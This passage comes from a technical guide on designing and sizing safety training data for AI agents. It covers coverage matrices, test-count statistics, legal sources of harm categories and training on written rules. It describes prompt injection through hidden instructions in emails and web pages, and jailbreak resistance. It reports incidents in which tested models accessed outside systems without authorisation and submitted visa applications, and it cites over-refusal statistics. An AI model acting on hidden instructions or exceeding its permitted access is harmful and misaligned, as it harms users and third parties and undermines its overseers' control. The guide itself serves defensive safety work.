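| OpenAI, high-stakes actions | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| OpenAI, automated trading | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| HIPAA, genetic data | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With $m = 20$, nine of the ten rules have enough examples, so coverage is 90%. But the dataset has no scenario in which an outsider hides instructions in data. The agent would learn what to do when a salesperson asks for a customer's private number, but not when a web page tells it to send that number to a stranger.

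Coverage also depends on the threshold $m$. It falls from 100% at $m = 1$ to 30% at $m = 50$, so a percentage means little without its threshold. Counting cells instead of rows makes the gap easier to see, because only 23 of the 40 cells (58%) have five or more examples.

Good behavior in one column is weak evidence of good behavior in another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the safety rankings (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 had an unsafe score of 4% on AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful tasks, but followed the hidden instructions in essentially every AgentDojo test. Grok 4.20 scored 74% on AgentHarm and followed the hidden instructions in 40% of AgentDojo tests. Results can also differ within a column. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in InjecAgent, another test of hidden instructions, so a single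 benchmark may not be enough to assess even one column.

### Examples with several tags

Suppose all 35 runs in the Article 22 row also carry the tag for OpenAI's clause on high-stakes actions. The two rows add up to 85 but contain only 50 different runs. If no other runs overlap, the whole table has 400 links and 365 examples.

It is reasonable to count a run in both rows, because it can help teach both rules, but the sum of the rows is then not the number of examples. *Bench-2-CoP* assigned 200,788 propensity tags to its 194,955 questions, so some questions must have more than one. Its coverage figure for harmful manipulation, 88.2%, adds the counts for five categories that can overlap, and most of the total comes from hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concerned the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

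Article 22 also has no examples of its own, so the agent may never have practiced a case that Article 22 covers and OpenAI's clause doesn't. A stricter method divides each example equally among its clauses, which leaves Article 22 with 17.5 examples and lowers coverage to 80%. The simplest remedy is to list every clause that shares all its examples with another and write a few scenarios that fall under that clause alone.

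### How many clean tests a clause needs

To find out whether an agent follows a clause, the developer needs held-out tests, meaning scenarios that never appear in training. Suppose the agent passes all $n$ of them. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

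The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for these researchers, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that zero recorded events don't prove a treatment harmless.

| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
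| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that passes sixty tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 5%, which would mean breaking the rule about 50 times in 1,000 relevant tasks. The developer should choose the highest failure rate it could accept and calculate the number of tests, $n$, from it. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing how often agents cause damage, takes this approach and calls for a few hundred runs per cell to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

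One failure in 60 tests raises the upper bound to about 7.7%, and a test set that allows for one failure needs 93 scenarios to support a bound of 5%.

Pooling clauses doesn't reduce the number of tests each one needs. Ten clauses with 60 clean tests each give 600 tests, which bound the average failure rate at 0.5%, but the agent could still fail one of the clauses 5% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, likewise applies the rule separately to subgroups such as age groups. With many clauses, some clean results will be due to luck. If an agent had a 5% failure rate on each of 200 clauses, it would still pass all 60 tests on about nine of them.

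### Why near-duplicates don't count

The formula assumes each test is an independent chance to fail. Suppose a developer writes six scenarios and makes ten versions of each by changing names and amounts. An agent that spots the trap in one version will probably spot it in the other nine, so the 60 tests provide much less information than 60 separate scenarios would.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics:

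$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of versions per scenario and $\rho$ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). With $k = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 60 tests count as about 32 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 9%. With $\rho = 1$, they count as six, and the bound is 39%. Kaur calls using $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the formula a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for published results.

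Repeated runs of the same scenario count as one test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of a small chat model gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts, and it recommends at least three runs per prompt. For an agent that can send money or delete files, it's sensible to count the scenario as failed if any run fails.

If a test scenario nearly duplicates a training scenario, the agent may simply remember the answer, so each family of scenarios should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Even then, the bound holds only for situations like those in the tests. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real user queries. However, those queries came from ordinary use, and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks.

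### AIR-Bench 2024

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains the main published comparison between regulatory categories and existing safety tests. It checks three benchmarks against the 45 level 3 categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy. HarmBench covered 12 categories (27%), HEx-PHI covered 23 (51%), and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32 (71%). None of the three covered automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity or discrimination against protected groups. These figures show only whether a benchmark addressed a category, not how many prompts it had for that category.

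AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts covering all 314 detailed categories. Language models drafted the prompts, and experts usually edited each one two or three times, until every category had five to ten good ones. GPT-4o then wrote two variants of each prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appeals to an authority, and people reviewed these too. The average category has 18 prompts, which implies about six distinct ideas in three versions each. If a model passed 18 independent prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 15%, using the exact form of the rule of three at 95% confidence. With six independent prompts, it could be as high as 39%. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding weak categories, but it has too few prompts per category to certify that a model is strong in one.

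GPT-4o also graded the answers, with separate instructions for each category. To check its grades, five of the researchers graded 1,716 answers themselves, and Cohen's kappa between their grades and GPT-4o's was 0.86. An earlier grader that used one set of instructions for all categories had reached 0.69. The 1,716 answers came from 78 prompts, so the audit covered at most a quarter of the categories.

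Refusal varied widely by category. The 22 models were most consistent in refusing requests for hate speech and least consistent in refusing requests for advice in regulated fields, such as law and medicine. Refusal also varied within categories. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 70% of requests for automated decisions overall, but more than 90% of those on social scoring and less than 20% of those on housing or jobs.

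Overall refusal rates in 2024 ranged from 15% to 89%, but those models are several generations old. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduces results from October 2025, in which GPT-5 scored 0.93, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* tested 14 models with rewritten prompts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The other twelve scored between 0.17 and 0.89, and their weakest categories were still regulated advice and automated decisions.

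Low refusal in those two categories can be appropriate. One of the original prompts asks a bank's assistant to decide whether a customer qualifies for a loan. Current usage policies allow AI to help with such decisions if a person reviews them. The best response may therefore be a recommendation to a loan officer, but AIR-Bench 2024 gives full marks only for refusing.

It also tests chat prompts, not agents. In a coverage matrix, all 5,694 prompts would fall under "no tools", "user" and "decline". A developer can reuse its categories and some of its ideas, but a high score wouldn't show whether an agent would email out a customer list.

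### What to report beside coverage

Coverage counts the effort a developer has put into each clause, not how safely the agent behaves. A dataset could have 100% coverage and still teach the agent very little, or teach it to refuse everything. The developer should therefore also report:

- the violation rate for each clause on held-out scenarios, with its upper bound
- the false refusal rate, which measures over-refusal
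- how often the agent completes its tasks without breaking a rule
- how severe the violations are
- how much results vary between runs
- incidents after release

Few benchmarks measure all of this. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues examined, 24 measured only safety and two weighted violations by severity. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on a benchmark that doesn't test legitimate tasks. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of legitimate biology research requests.

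*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report both unsafe behavior and false refusals. The system corrects an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on a computer. It cut one agent's rate of unsafe behavior from 66.5% to 13.0%, and its average false refusal rate across the tests was 5.1%, compared with 22.2% for a conventional monitor.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but wider use and better reporting may explain part of the rise. A developer should therefore divide its own incident count by the number of agent runs. It should also link each incident to a clause, so that clauses with good coverage but repeated incidents stand out.

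## Deciding which harms get the most training data

A coverage matrix can show that a clause has 20 examples, but not whether it should have 20 or 2,000. Every trajectory costs money to generate, label and review, so on a fixed budget, more examples for one category mean fewer for another. A developer can divide the budget by legal obligation or by expected harm, and the two methods often give different allocations.

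### Following the law or following the harm

Compliance-driven allocation assigns the most training examples to the clauses that impose the strictest duties, carry the highest penalties and are most likely to come up in an audit. Risk-driven allocation puts them in the categories where they prevent the most harm, which depends on how serious a failure is, how often the situation comes up and how much extra training reduces failures.

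Suppose the furniture wholesaler's office agent almost never handles photos but reads hundreds of emails a day from strangers. A team focused on compliance would devote much of the training data to the ban on sorting people by biometric data in Article 5 of the AI Act, because breaches of that article carry the Act's highest fines. A team focused on risk would devote more to instructions hidden in emails, which Article 5 doesn't mention.

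The best argument for following the law when allocating training data is that developers shouldn't decide alone which harms matter. A developer that sets its own weights can give a low weight to harms that are expensive to fix, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that weight is a sincere estimate. Legislators answer to voters, and anyone can read the clauses they pass. A company also can't excuse a breach of one legal duty by complying with another. For example, a lender whose agent deceives borrowers can't defend itself by showing that the agent rarely leaks data.

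The law gives little guidance on how many examples a clause needs. The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for all ten practices in Article 5, so developers can't use the fines to rank manipulation against face scraping. Giving every clause the same number of examples doesn't solve this, because a ban that drafters happened to split into six points would get six times the data. Audits can also mislead. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake an audit's limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside its scope. Desai's firm sells such audits, but the warning is sound, and a developer who trains an agent to pass the audit will miss the same risks.

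The argument for allocating training data according to harm is simpler. The data is meant to prevent harm, and another thousand examples do little good in a category where the agent hardly ever fails. This method can also cover a harm before any law addresses it.

One objection to dividing the data to reduce total harm is that a mild or rare harm can get very little data even if the law bans it outright, and the people who suffer that harm gain nothing from a lower total. Another is that the estimates of harm are largely guesswork. A small model of the data budget shows how much these objections matter.

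### The square-root rule

Suppose the agent's failure rate in category $i$ is $a_i/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of training examples in thousands and $a_i$ is the failure rate after the first thousand. The weight $w_i$ is the harm from one failure multiplied by how often the situation arises. With a total budget of $N$ thousand examples, the developer wants to minimize

$$H = \sum_i \frac{w_i a_i}{n_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

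A small increase in $n_i$ lowers the total at a rate of $w_i a_i / n_i^2$. If this rate were higher in one category than in another, the developer could reduce total harm by moving examples between them. At the best split, it must therefore equal the same number $\lambda$ in every category:

$$\frac{w_i a_i}{n_i^2} = \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_i \propto \sqrt{w_i a_i}$$

The next table applies the rule to 8,000 examples, using invented inputs. Each category has one clause, so dividing the examples equally among clauses gives each category about 2,667.

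| Leaf category | $w$ | $a$ | $w \times a$ | Examples by the rule | Failure rate | Failure rate with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding AI's part in a decision | 10 | 10% | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 3.8% |
| Reading personal data without authorization | 20 | 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in retrieved data | 100 | 25% | 25 | 5,000 | 5% | 9.4% |

The square roots of the products 1, 4 and 25 are 1, 2 and 5, so the rule divides the examples among the categories in the ratio 1:2:5. Total harm is 8 under the rule and 11.25 with equal shares, or about 41% more. If the mildest category had six clauses and the others one each, dividing the examples equally among clauses would give that category 6,000 of the 8,000 examples and raise total harm to 29.

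Dividing the budget in proportion to the products, as 1:4:25, also gives a total of 11.25, the same as equal shares. The first examples in a category prevent the most failures, so giving very few to even a mild category leaves many preventable failures.

In the table, the agent hides AI's part in a decision 10% of the time under the rule, compared with 3.8% under equal shares. A lawyer might object to this because, if the law requires disclosure, a lower total won't satisfy the regulator.

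### Inputs that nobody knows well

The weights are the hardest input to estimate. A developer can count how often its agents read email, but not how often a hidden instruction succeeded without anyone noticing. It also has to compare different kinds of harm, such as a leaked private phone number and a wrongly rejected job application, and reasonable people will disagree about which is worse.

The developer could measure the failure rates by training several versions of a small model on different amounts of data for one category, then testing each on held-out scenarios. This takes many tests, because even 60 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 5%, about as large as the differences in the table. The results may also not carry over to a larger model.

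The formula is also an assumption. If failures were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, the best shares would be roughly 1:2.5:8.5 instead of 1:2:5. Training on one category can also reduce failures in another, since an agent that learns to ask before making a payment may also ask before deleting a folder. Some failures may persist no matter how many examples the developer adds. A constant failure rate doesn't change the best split, but it is a reason to look for another safeguard. For instance, the wholesaler could have its database connector block sales staff from seeing private numbers, which would leave much less for training to prevent.

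The square root reduces the effect of estimation errors. If the developer overestimates or underestimates the product for hidden instructions by a factor of four, total harm rises from 8 to 8.9, still well below the 11.25 from equal shares. A hundredfold error in either direction raises it to 23, about twice the total from equal shares. Errors that large are most likely for catastrophic harms, because there are few past cases to learn from. The rule is therefore useful for everyday harms with rough estimates, but people should set the share for catastrophic harms by judgment and be open about doing so.

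### How two prohibitions entered the AI Act

Both methods need a list of harms, and much of that list depends on decisions the developer doesn't control. The 2026 bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material are a well-documented example of how legislators make such decisions.

The bans are part of the Digital Omnibus, a law with a different main purpose. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) describes it as part of a program to simplify EU rules and improve competitiveness. Spain proposed adding a prohibition during the negotiations. Governments' replies, collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), were mixed:

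- Ireland supported the idea but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended effects.
- Belgium supported the aim, provided that it didn't delay the rest of the law.
- Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law.
- Finland opposed adding prohibited practices to this law, because it could delay changes that companies needed to know about well before August 2026.

Negotiators reached a deal on May 7. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to the scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which the news service calls a "digital nudifier" app.

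Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, gave two reasons for the bans in a statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. He said the ban on nudification apps was a key part of Parliament's negotiating mandate, and that the new rules would provide tools to act when providers failed to deal with systems that compromise fundamental rights or human dignity. The Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that Ireland's minister for AI called the prohibition a "vital protection". Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). That vote covered the whole package, so it doesn't measure support for the bans alone.

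The main criticism comes from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups. Its joint position with eight other organizations, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), accepts that the harms are real and severe but objects to how legislators dealt with them. Article 112 of the Act already lets the Commission propose changes to the list of prohibited practices every year. EDRi argues that legislators avoided a proper assessment and consultation, including with the communities affected, by using the Omnibus instead. It also fears that the ban on intimate material is too broad and will encourage companies to filter out consensual adult content, sexual health information and security research.

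Finally, EDRi objects to what legislators left out. Police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, and EU companies may still export systems they can't sell at home. EDRi calls this a "selective recognition of harms", which depends on whose experiences attract political and media attention.

The complaint about process is fair, but it isn't evidence that the bans were a mistake. A separate amendment would have needed its own proposal and votes, so it would probably have taken longer. For training data, the complaint about omissions matters more. A developer who followed Article 5 had two new categories to fill with training data by December 2, 2026, but no category for an agent that looks for signs of lying in recordings of asylum interviews, because the Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education.

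To reduce over-filtering, some of the training data for the new category on intimate material should be lawful requests that look similar to prohibited ones, such as a request to publish a clinic's leaflet on contraception.

### Codes, standards, company lawyers and data suppliers

The risks named in a code of practice affect which harms the training data covers. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code must assess its four specified systemic risks, which don't include discrimination. Discrimination gets the same attention only if a provider identifies it as a systemic risk of its model.

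Standards bodies influence the timing of rules as well as their content. The draft Omnibus law cited late technical standards as one reason why complying with the high-risk rules was harder than expected, and legislators then postponed those rules by a year or more. EDRi argues that guidance and more resources for the authorities would have been a better response. The delay has little direct effect on agent training because most of the postponed rules are duties for providers, but a developer who ranks clauses by legal urgency would now rank them lower.

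Other bodies work on practices that may later become standards. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to develop best practice with companies and others, without trying to make it mandatory (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Certification can also influence training. Desai describes a joint offering that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certification called AIUC-1. The offering includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents, so a developer who wants the certificate has a strong reason to train on whatever those tests cover.

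Company policies can treat the same category in opposite ways. For example, personalized letters to voters could violate OpenAI's policy but be acceptable under Anthropic's.

Legal teams also make decisions that outsiders can't easily check. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a provider may decide that its system isn't high-risk even though the system operates in a high-risk area. The provider must still register the system in a public database, but EDRi reports that, since the Omnibus, the entry no longer has to include the reasons for the decision. A developer should keep its own record of those reasons, because they may explain why a group of scenarios got no training data.

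Data suppliers make the final choices about which harms get the most training data. *AgentDoG* didn't base its categories on legal texts, and anyone who trains on such data accepts the supplier's choices and their gaps. A supplier paid a fixed price per accepted trajectory also has an incentive to deliver the categories that pass quality control most easily. The contract should therefore set the number of trajectories for each category, and the developer should check a sample against the coverage matrix before paying for the rest.

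### The White House accord in December 2026

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

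The accord set no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
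| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

As of early December 2026, the companies had promised minimum standards but were not yet required to have them. Because the standards are internal, they may differ from company to company. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, and Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. A developer can't yet derive a category list from the standards and should record them as "pending" among its source texts.

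The accord consists mostly of provider duties, but it contains at least one conduct rule, which calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses "unexpected" instead of "unintended". A labeler can't observe what anyone intended or expected, so the definition sheet should refer to access beyond the systems and permissions listed in the scenario.

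That rule follows several incidents at the companies that signed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. In October, another incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

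Incidents are a sensible source of rules because they show what agents do, but they overrepresent harms that someone can see. An unauthorized visa application leaves a record at a government office, while an agent that quietly ranks older applicants lower may never cause an incident.

### Harms that fall between the lists

A harm may be missing because someone overlooked it, because it is too minor to matter or too hard to observe, or because someone had a political or commercial reason to leave it out. The reasons in this table are judgments, and several could apply to the same harm.

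| What the agent does | Where the lists stop | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fills a shared calendar with short meetings that nobody needs | No source text covers it | Low risk |
| Makes a lonely user gradually more dependent on it over six months | NIST names emotional attachment, but a single run rarely shows it | Poor observability |
| Looks for signs of lying in asylum interviews | Article 5 bans emotion recognition only at work and in education | Politics |
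| Builds a prohibited scoring system for a client outside the EU | EU companies may still export such systems | Commercial interest |
| Sets a punishing pace for warehouse machines and the people who work beside them | The Omnibus moved machinery from the Act's general high-risk rules to separate product law | Politics and commercial interest |

To judge whether a harm is low-risk, the developer should consider the worst plausible case as well as the number of incidents. A lack of reports is weak evidence of low risk if nobody could have noticed the harm. The developer can often make such a harm observable by changing the scenario, such as by using paired runs for bias or a simulated user who returns over many sessions.

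Political and commercial reasons are harder to establish, but negotiating records can help. EDRi attributes the change for machinery to intense pressure from industry and the German government, and argues that machinery law isn't designed to deal with bias or the monitoring of workers. EDRi campaigned against the whole Omnibus, so its account needs checking against others. Harm to workers was also missing from every company policy in AIR 2024. Companies that sell AI to employers have an interest in limiting rules on such harm, but this is only circumstantial evidence of a motive.

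A developer's reason for omitting a harm should affect how much training data that harm gets. Low risk justifies leaving it out. If the harm is hard to observe, the developer can justify a delay while someone designs a better scenario. Political or commercial reasons don't reduce the harm to the people affected, so the developer should weigh it like any other.

### A legal minimum, a risk share and a reserve

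A mixed scheme can address most of the objections to both methods. The developer sets a minimum number of examples for every conduct rule, reserves some of the budget for harms that don't appear in any regulation or usage policy, and divides the rest according to risk. This proposal still needs testing on agents.

Here it is applied to the three categories from the square-root example, with a reserve of 10% and a minimum of 1,500 examples per category:

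| | Square-root rule only | With the reserve | With the reserve and the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding AI's part in a decision | 1,000 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Reading personal data without authorization | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,629 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in retrieved data | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,071 |
| Reserve | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total harm from the three categories | 8.0 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

The minimum raises total harm by about 4%, from 8.9 to 9.3, but the agent hides AI's part in a decision in about 7% of cases instead of 11%. That tradeoff seems reasonable, given that disclosure is a legal duty. The reserve appears to raise total harm more, but only because the total leaves out the harms the reserve is meant to prevent.

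The order of the calculation affects total harm. The developer should first apply the square-root rule to everything outside the reserve, then raise any category that falls below the minimum, and then divide what remains among the others. If it instead gave each category 1,500 examples first and split only the remaining 2,700 by the rule, total harm would be 10.2.

The minimum per clause must also leave part of the data budget to divide by risk. With 200 conduct rules and 40,000 trajectories, a minimum of 50 takes up at most a quarter of the budget, and less if some trajectories count toward several clauses. A minimum of 200 could use all of it. Fifty examples are enough to include compliant cases, exceptions and more than one source of harmful intent. For child sexual abuse material, the minimum should be only short requests and refusals. Held-out tests need a separate budget, because a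 mild category needs as many tests as a severe one to support the same bound on its failure rate.

The developer should spend the reserve on scenarios based on new incidents, user complaints and the findings of testers who don't work from the list of clauses. If a test model submits visa applications without authorization, the developer can write scenarios about it that week, without waiting for a government to publish a rule. These scenarios' provenance tags should cite the developer's own rule and the incident report. Someone outside the legal team should control this money, because lawyers will want to spend it on covering more clauses. Any money left near the end of a training round can go to the categories with the highest remaining risk.

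## Training on the rules themselves or on fixed categories

After choosing which rules to teach and how many examples to give each one, a developer has to decide whether to show the model the rules themselves. The furniture wholesaler's agent could learn from labeled runs that it shouldn't give sales staff private phone numbers. Training could also teach it the wording of the rule, or the wholesaler could include the wording in the agent's instructions for every run.

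### Where each design keeps the rule

Suppose the wholesaler changes the rule, so that sales staff may see a private number if the customer has agreed. The cost of that change depends on the design:

| Design | Location of the rule | Cost of an update | How to trace a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories: train on labeled examples | The model's weights, as a pattern learned from examples | New labels and examples, and another training run | Provenance tags on similar training examples |
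| Trained-in text: teach the model to recall the policy and reason from it | The model's weights, as learned wording and reasoning | New reasoning examples and another training run | The model's written reasoning, if it cites the rule |
| Text at the time of use: a policy-conditioned model | A document that comes with each task | An edit to the document, and new tests | The saved version of the document, and any rule the model cites |

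These traces provide weaker evidence than they appear to. A tag shows only what the developer tried to teach, written reasoning can misstate a rule, and a saved document proves only that the model had the text available.

Another drawback of supplying the text is that comprehensive policies make contexts long, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes. With 200 definition sheets of 400 words each, an agent would have to process 80,000 words of rules before every task. It could instead read a 20-word description of each sheet and open the three that seem relevant, for a total of 5,200 words, but it might open the wrong ones.

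### Anthropic's constitution

Written rules can shape a model's behavior even if the model is never shown them. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of principles called a constitution. An AI evaluates its own outputs by how well they comply with the principles, according to BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses. For example, given a principle on privacy, it might prefer a reply that offers the business number to one that reveals a customer's private number. Training then makes replies like the preferred one more likely.

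According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), Constitutional AI uses its principles only to generate training labels and doesn't give the model their text. That would make it closest to training on labeled examples. This description comes from a competitor and dates from 2024, so it may not fit how Anthropic trains Claude now.

A developer using this method can tag each comparison with the principle behind it. If a principle changes, a model can redo the comparisons far more cheaply than people could, but the developer still has to retrain.

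### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a method that does teach the text, and used it for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Fine-tune it with the procedure that OpenAI later reused for GPT-5, in which the specification is in the prompt while a model writes the examples but not during training. A reward model that can read the specification filters the examples. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the trained model learns what they contain as well as how to apply them.
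3. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the reward model again has access to the specification.

Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. In a published example, a user encoded a request for payment methods the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the request, recalled the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and refused.

OpenAI argues that a model trained on labeled examples has to infer the rule from them, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary unclear. Its o1 model did better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and at answering harmless requests. This is only moderate evidence for the method, since o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training.

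The safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe for GPT-5 builds on deliberative alignment and came with a rule change. The old specification told the model to refuse prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model's response depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. A model trained on the old specification would probably keep refusing requests for such an overview until someone retrained it.

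### STAR-1, a public version of the recipe

OpenAI's method relied on proprietary data. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, applied the same idea to chat models with public data and written policies that others can inspect:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961.
2. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy gives an objective, the rules and the expected responses.
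3. GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more categories.
4. DeepSeek-R1 read each request with the matching policy and wrote its reasoning and an answer.
5. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, for applying only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.
6. A program removed examples from overrepresented sources and categories until 1,000 were left.

The finished examples contain the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy. Fine-tuning five small and medium-sized models on them raised the average share of safe answers by 40 percentage points and lowered scores on reasoning tests by 1.1 points. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, safety rose from 55.7% to 94.6% after 45 minutes of training on eight graphics cards.

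That is a large gain for 1,000 examples, but every request in the dataset is harmful, and the safety score doesn't measure over-refusal.

The data can also be traced only to a category, not to a source clause, because each policy blends rules from several companies. A developer could fix this by numbering the rules in each policy, recording the source clauses for each rule, and requiring the reasoning to cite the rule it relies on by number.

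Sorting mistakes matter more in this design than in ordinary labeling because the category determines which policy the teacher model reads. For example, GPT-4o put a request for help with a deceptive email to steal bank details under privacy, and a privacy policy may contain little about fraud.

### Putting the law in an agent's instructions

*EU-Agent-Bench*, from October 2025, is the most direct test here of whether agents act lawfully and whether giving them the law helps. It has 600 harmless requests, reworded from 60 originals and split evenly among six areas of EU law. The agent can carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. Each model got each request ten times, and a run counted as unlawful if any argument in its tool calls broke the rubric.

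| Model | Lawful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 44.5–60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.2–58.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 37.4–53.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 36.2–54.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 32.3–49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 29.0–47.3% |

The intervals account for related requests producing similar results, and they are 16 to 19 points wide, so much of the ranking could change with a different set of requests. Larger models weren't clearly better. Of the three Qwen models, the smallest did best and the middle-sized one did worst.

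The scores leave out every run in which the model didn't call the necessary tool, which was most of the runs in the worst category. This could distort the comparison. If a cautious model didn't call the tool when it was unsure about the law, the benchmark would drop those runs and keep the ones in which it called the tool.

To test the effect of the legal text, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash instructions containing the relevant articles and an explicit order to comply. Its share of lawful runs stayed close to the original level. The paper calls the difference negligible in one place and the text "helpful" in another. The intervals are so wide that a modest effect in either direction would be hard to detect.

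The test is too limited to show that supplying rules doesn't work. It covered one model and used raw legislation, and all seven models are now several generations old. A rule such as "sales staff may not see the field `private_phone`" gives an agent much more guidance on which argument to choose than an article of the GDPR does. A developer could rerun the test with no text, with the legal articles and with the definition sheet to see whether translating the law into concrete rules is worth the effort.

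### OpenAI's open safety classifier

Most of the evidence on supplying rules at the time of use comes from models that judge content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with their reasoning. An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples without ever seeing the policy, so it must be retrained whenever the policy changes. Developers using gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy text instead. Policies can also be shared as documents. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

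The models are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on policy-labeling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. To reduce this share, small, fast classifiers first pick out content on subjects such as biology, and Safety Reasoner then evaluates only that content.

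OpenAI recommends the approach for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects, and when a developer has few examples or can accept slower answers. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still perform better.

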